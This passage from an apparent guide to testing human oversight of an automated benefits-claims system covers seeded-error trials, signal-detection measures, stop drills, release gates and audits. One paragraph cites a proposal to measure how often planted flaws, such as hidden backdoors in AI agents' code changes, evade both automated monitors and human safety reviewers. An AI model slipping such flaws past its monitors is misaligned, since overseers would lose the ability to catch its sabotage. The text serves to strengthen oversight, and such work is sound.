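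The office might require a recall of at least 65% at the lower end of the range, while holding no more claims than its officers can review. It might also require accuracy near the threshold to be within two points of the scores, and apply the recall requirement to each group separately. Officers can review every claim from groups that are too small to test.

### Replaying past incidents

The office then runs the original inputs from known failures through the new version in a test environment. The failures might include the payslip on which the scanner read €900 as €9,000, the forty wrong refusals of carers, and the day when a new claim form sent 1,600 claims to the officers. The office can also use incidents from elsewhere. For example, any system that checks income should be able to handle the case of the student who would have been accused of hiding earnings under Robodebt's averaging.

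A replayed incident passes if the system now gets the case right or holds it before anything takes effect. The surge passes if the current staff could clear the backlog before the interim payments begin. Developers can fix an incident too narrowly, for example with a rule that catches only €9,000, so each replay should include variations, such as €1,200 misread as €12,000.

A replay of past failures can only cover those that somebody noticed, so it will miss wrong refusals that nobody appealed unless an audit found them.

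### Measuring what reviewers notice

In the trial with real reviewers, officers work through a queue that contains seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among ordinary cases. The office has to measure both the share of these errors that officers catch and how often they object to correct proposals, because an officer who objects to everything would catch every error.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory for this. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, which is how ready they are to report an error given the evidence they perceive. Let H be the hit rate, the share of wrong proposals that an officer objects to, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of right proposals that the officer objects to. The standard formulas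 are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ ("d-prime") measures sensitivity and c, the criterion, measures response bias. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. An officer with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. The officer's criterion is about 0.2, a small positive value, which means the officer leans slightly towards leaving proposals alone. Someone who objects at random has a d′ of 0.

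The table compares four officers. The last column applies their rates to a day's 800 held claims, of which the model got 150 wrong.

| Officer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Wrong decisions leaving the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 | 95 |
| Ben | 53% | 2% | 2.1 | 1.0 | 84 |
| Carla | 94% | 30% | 2.1 | −0.5 | 204 |
| David | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.3 | 290 |

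Anna, Ben and Carla are equally good at telling right proposals from wrong ones, but they need different amounts of evidence before they object. David catches as many errors as Anna, but his sensitivity is about half hers. Confirming every proposal would have resulted in 150 wrong decisions, so Carla and David make the outcome worse despite their high hit rates. Ben has the fewest wrong decisions in total, but he lets 70 of the model's mistakes through. If most of those are wrong refusals to families facing eviction, Anna may do less harm.

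An officer with a low d′ may need better documents, more time or more training, while one with a high c may need less pressure from supervisors, as the Polish clerks probably did.

Measuring accuracy alone can miss a shift in people's criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they say yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked without help, some saw recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI support but got no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to accept a theme than the unaided group did. Those who only explored the evidence kept roughly the same criterion as the unaided group, but they took longest, at 48.5 seconds per judgment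 compared with 28.9 for people given a plain recommendation. Knowing more about the task improved people's sensitivity, which is their ability to tell when a theme was present and when it wasn't, but had no effect on their criterion.

The task was a word puzzle and the participants were members of the public, so the size of the shift may differ for benefits officers. The study is still a good reason to report H and F separately.

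Langer, Baum and Schlicker also apply the theory to unfair outputs. For these, the office has to choose a standard of fairness before it can say which objections count as hits. Otherwise, two officers with different ideas of fairness could get different scores for the same decisions.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose officers catch all 60 seeded errors in a trial. The method that put an upper limit on selective risk also works for their miss rate, p. With no misses, it solves (1 − p)^60 = 5%, which gives

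p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%

The office can therefore be 95% confident only that officers miss fewer than about 5% of such errors. A handy approximation for the upper limit after a perfect result is 3 divided by the number of errors. (A perfect result also makes z infinite, so analysts usually add half a hit and half a miss before calculating d′.)

If officers miss six of 60 wrong proposals, their true miss rate could be as high as 19%, so the trial shows that they catch at least 80% of errors. Seven misses would be too many to show this. If the trial also includes 240 right proposals and officers overturn at most six, their false-alarm rate is below 5% with the same confidence. Even if both true rates were at these limits, about 60 wrong decisions a day would leave the queue, which is within the 62 the office can allow if it wants no more than 200 a day in total. Anna's rates would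 produce 95, so she would fail because of her false alarms.

Three hundred reviews of 12 minutes each take 60 hours, or a day's work for ten officers. Specialists also have to confirm beforehand that the 240 proposals treated as right are correct. About a fifth of the proposals in the trial are wrong, which is close to the 19% in the real queue. A higher share would make officers more alert than usual.

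The result describes the team as a whole, since each of the 27 officers sees only two or three of the seeded errors. Judging a single officer takes much longer. If the office plants one error a day among an officer's 30 claims, it needs 60 working days to collect 60 results.

The office should also plant some errors before the routing code runs, because officers can't catch a mistake that never reaches the queue. If 52% of mistakes reach an officer and officers catch 80% of those, the whole process catches only 42%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes such an end-to-end test for companies whose AI agents do research and write code. It would measure the share of planted flaws, such as a hidden backdoor in a code change, that both the automated monitors and the staff miss. Less than 0.01% of the agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety reviewers, and no company has published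 a comparable test of those reviewers.

### Forced errors in the Spanish guide

In its non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends seeding errors to counter automation bias. The provider can build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The deployer then uses this mode before release and in training, and analyses how people respond.

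In one of the guide's examples, a system proposes amounts of financial aid for families. In forced-error mode, it suggests an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right amount. In another example, a doctor has to spot an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values. Requiring the right answer as well as an objection makes it harder to pass by guessing. The guide doesn't specify how many errors to include or how many of them people must catch.

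Under the guide, providers should make the mode available only in test environments, because in live use it could cause a real mistake. This makes sense for insulin, but people in a test know they are being watched, so they may check more carefully than they would late on a Friday with forty claims waiting.

AESIA also assumes that an official validates every aid proposal, which it generally recommends for high-risk systems even when there are many decisions. Forced errors could then appear anywhere, including among high-scoring proposals. At the benefits office, by contrast, an officer would never see an error that scores 0.97.

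### Fake bombs in airport luggage

Airports test security officers during live work with threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The officer soon learns whether they caught it. Real threats are so rare that officers would otherwise get almost no practice or feedback. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends planting test cases for people who oversee software security for a similar reason. It cites research in which experts became less vigilant when automation was reliably right and more vigilant again when its reliability varied.

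*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that officers at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to screening. A minimum hit rate alone has the weakness shown in David's figures, because officers can raise their hit rate by stopping more bags.

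The fake images also have to look real. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images, the officers found something unrealistic in 34%. Some bombs seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, and some guns lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide one. The officers found such problems in 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags.

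If officers learn to spot fakes, their scores will overstate how well they detect real threats. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by having 83 other officers search the same images. Threats badly aligned with the rest of the luggage were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimated that without the badly aligned threats, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. This increase is small, so unrealistic images don't make the scores useless. Neither study compared airports with and without projection, so they can't show whether projection helps officers find real bombs.

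The benefits office could also plant errors in live work, using invented claimants so that no family receives a false refusal. The software must remove each planted claim after the officer decides it, and a unit test should confirm that no letter or payment can follow. The best planted errors are copies of mistakes that audits have found, with the names and amounts changed. Officers should know that the office plants errors, and why. They should also be able to report a claim that looks planted, so that the office can replace it.

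### Timing the stop and the reversal

A stop button that works in a demonstration can still fail on a busy morning if the person authorized to press it is on holiday. The office should run the drill during a normal shift, without telling staff the exact time. The drill begins when someone reports a serious fault and an observer starts a clock.

The observer records how long it takes to find someone with the authority to stop the system, when the last automatic decision goes out, and what happens to letters already at the printer and payments already with the bank. The office could pass if no automatic decision goes out more than 15 minutes after the report, every unfinished claim is in a queue that someone is watching, and families still get interim payments. The drill includes restarting the system, because a careless restart could pay some claimants twice. AESIA also calls for a mechanism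 to deactivate the system immediately and a plan for restoring the service.

Reversals need a separate drill, in which officers have to undo 20 automatic refusals that have already taken effect for test claimants. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides the delay in fixing a problem into the time until a monitor flags it, the time until a person reviews it and the time until that person's fix takes effect, and the same division works for benefits. If a wrong refusal takes two days to flag, one day to review and nine days to correct in the payment system, hiring more officers will barely shorten the delay.

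A reversal counts only when the claimant has the money and every other department has the corrected record. The office passes if all 20 claimants would have been paid before their rent was due. A team can check this because AESIA requires a record of both the system's action and the person's final action.

### The release gate and what reopens it

A release gate is a rule that the new version can't go live until it has passed every stage and a named person has approved the results. The office has to write down the pass marks before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a team that planned for 80% and scored 74% can decide afterwards that 74% is good enough. The approval should also cover staffing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says a person who lacks the competence, information or time for a decision should not count as oversight.

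The gate can apply separately to each group of claimants. If the system fails only for self-employed people, the office can release it for everyone else and have officers decide the self-employed claims.

A pass applies only to the combination of model, prompt, threshold and people that the office tested. Small changes can matter a great deal. In Yorke's experiment, accuracy across the eight setups ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that sent every answer scoring below 0.99 to a person sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the setup. At the benefits office, that would mean anywhere from 90 to 4,100 claims a day.

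Yorke's method of extracting the score partly explains this. The software read the model's probabilities at one point in the response, and when the model wrote out its reasoning first, that point could come before the final answer. A developer who adds "explain your reasoning" to a prompt could therefore send far too many cases to review, or almost none, while the accuracy figures look normal. Yorke did not test how reviewers would handle either situation.

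The table suggests which tests to repeat after a change.

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| New model version, including a provider's automatic update | Everything except the stop drill |
| Prompt, examples or method of reading the score | Routing, calibration, escalation recall and replay |
| Threshold or another trigger | Routing, escalation recall and replay, plus the reviewer trial if the mix of claims in the queue changes much |
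| What officers see on the screen | The reviewer trial |
| Many new officers, a higher workload or a new target | The reviewer trial and both drills |
| New law or claim form | Everything, after specialists have relabelled the sample |
| New payment or letter system | Routing and both drills |

Answers can vary between runs even when nothing has changed. Yorke ran one setup five times on the same questions, and 5.4% of the questions got a different answer at least once. A team that uses a language model should run the old version several times before attributing a difference to the new one.

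### Audits and alarms in use

After release, the office keeps auditing a random sample of its automatic decisions, since no trigger will flag mistakes the model makes with high confidence. It should also audit decisions where the officer agreed with the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this as a check for rubber-stamping. If officers catch 80% of the wrong proposals and overturn 4% of the right ones, they confirm 654 proposals a day, of which 30 are wrong. An audit of 100 confirmations should find about five mistakes. If it regularly finds ten, the office should repeat the reviewer trial.

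Alarms can reveal a problem sooner than audits. If the threshold normally holds 800 of 10,000 claims a day, the daily number would almost always fall between about 720 and 880 if only chance affected it. Real claims vary more than this because of weekends and deadlines, so the office should set the alarm's limits using data from its own past weeks. It can set similar alarms for waiting times, for the number of claims that go to the default because no one responded, and for the share of each group's claims that it holds. Each alarm has to go to someone who can pause automatic decisions, and who should do so if the alarm has no harmless explanation.

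The figures that software already collects are poor evidence on their own that oversight works, though organisations often prefer to track them. Override rates are as ambiguous as the approval rates for AI agents. Officers with the rates above overturn about 18% of held proposals and leave 56 wrong decisions a day. Officers who overturned 18% at random would have the same override rate but leave 241 wrong decisions a day.

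Review time has similar problems. An officer can leave a claim open over lunch, and an experienced one can settle a simple case in two minutes. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can read a medical file in Cigna's 1.2 seconds. A complete log shows that somebody clicked a button for every claim, but not that anyone read the claims. These figures can still help a team choose which decisions to audit, for example by checking more of an officer's decisions if their review times have suddenly halved.

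### Checklists or experiments?

Few organisations will do all this unless someone requires it, and it is not yet clear what regulators will accept. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways compliance testing could develop. In one, an auditor works through a checklist with items such as "There is a stop button" and "The human oversight person has received adequate training". In the other, researchers watch people oversee the system and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

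Checklists are cheap, familiar and easy to repeat across many companies, but an organisation can satisfy every item without preventing a single error. It is also hard to tell when a checklist is complete, because an auditor could keep adding items about skills, shift lengths or screen design.

Experiments provide evidence that oversight works, but they need specialists in human behaviour, a lot of staff time and often several studies. A result from one hospital may not apply to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the experiments, or whether a change of staff alone should trigger a new one. Some goals also lack an agreed right answer. For example, definitions of fairness can conflict. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat evaluating oversight as an unsolved problem.

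Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without a standard, small businesses could avoid useful AI because they can't tell whether they comply, while other organisations could defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best possible.

Existing guidance leans towards checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act into 66 verification activities, drawing on standards, audit manuals and research. It classifies each one as a control, which checks a process or safeguard, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. Calibration is classified as a test, but all seven activities for human oversight are controls. They include confirming that a person can take over at any time, assessing whether operators can supervise, and keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter.

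Buscemi and colleagues apply the list to software that detects cyberattacks on vehicles from the Swedish manufacturer Scania. Engineers can override the software's decisions, and a person verifies detections with low confidence. The case study doesn't report how often that person is right. Buscemi and colleagues say their list is neither exhaustive nor prescriptive, so others could add a reviewer trial to it. The draft EU standard on oversight has a heading on testing for automation bias, which may lead teams to add such a trial.

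Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. This probably requires too little testing, because a checklist can give a clear result about the wrong thing. It would be better to choose the method according to the type of claim. An auditor can confirm by looking that a stop button exists or that an officer has the authority to award a benefit, but confirming that officers catch the model's mistakes requires a trial with known mistakes.

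The reviewer trial is more practical for a large deployer than a small one. The benefits office needs ten of its 27 officers for one day, plus the specialists' time. An employer with one recruiter who reviews five applications a day would need 60 working days for the same 300 reviews. The provider could run the full trial with recruiters from several customers and supply the seeded applications, and each employer could then repeat a small part of it. A test with ten seeded errors can reveal a problem, such as a recruiter who misses six, but it can't establish a low miss rate, because even catching all ten is consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%.
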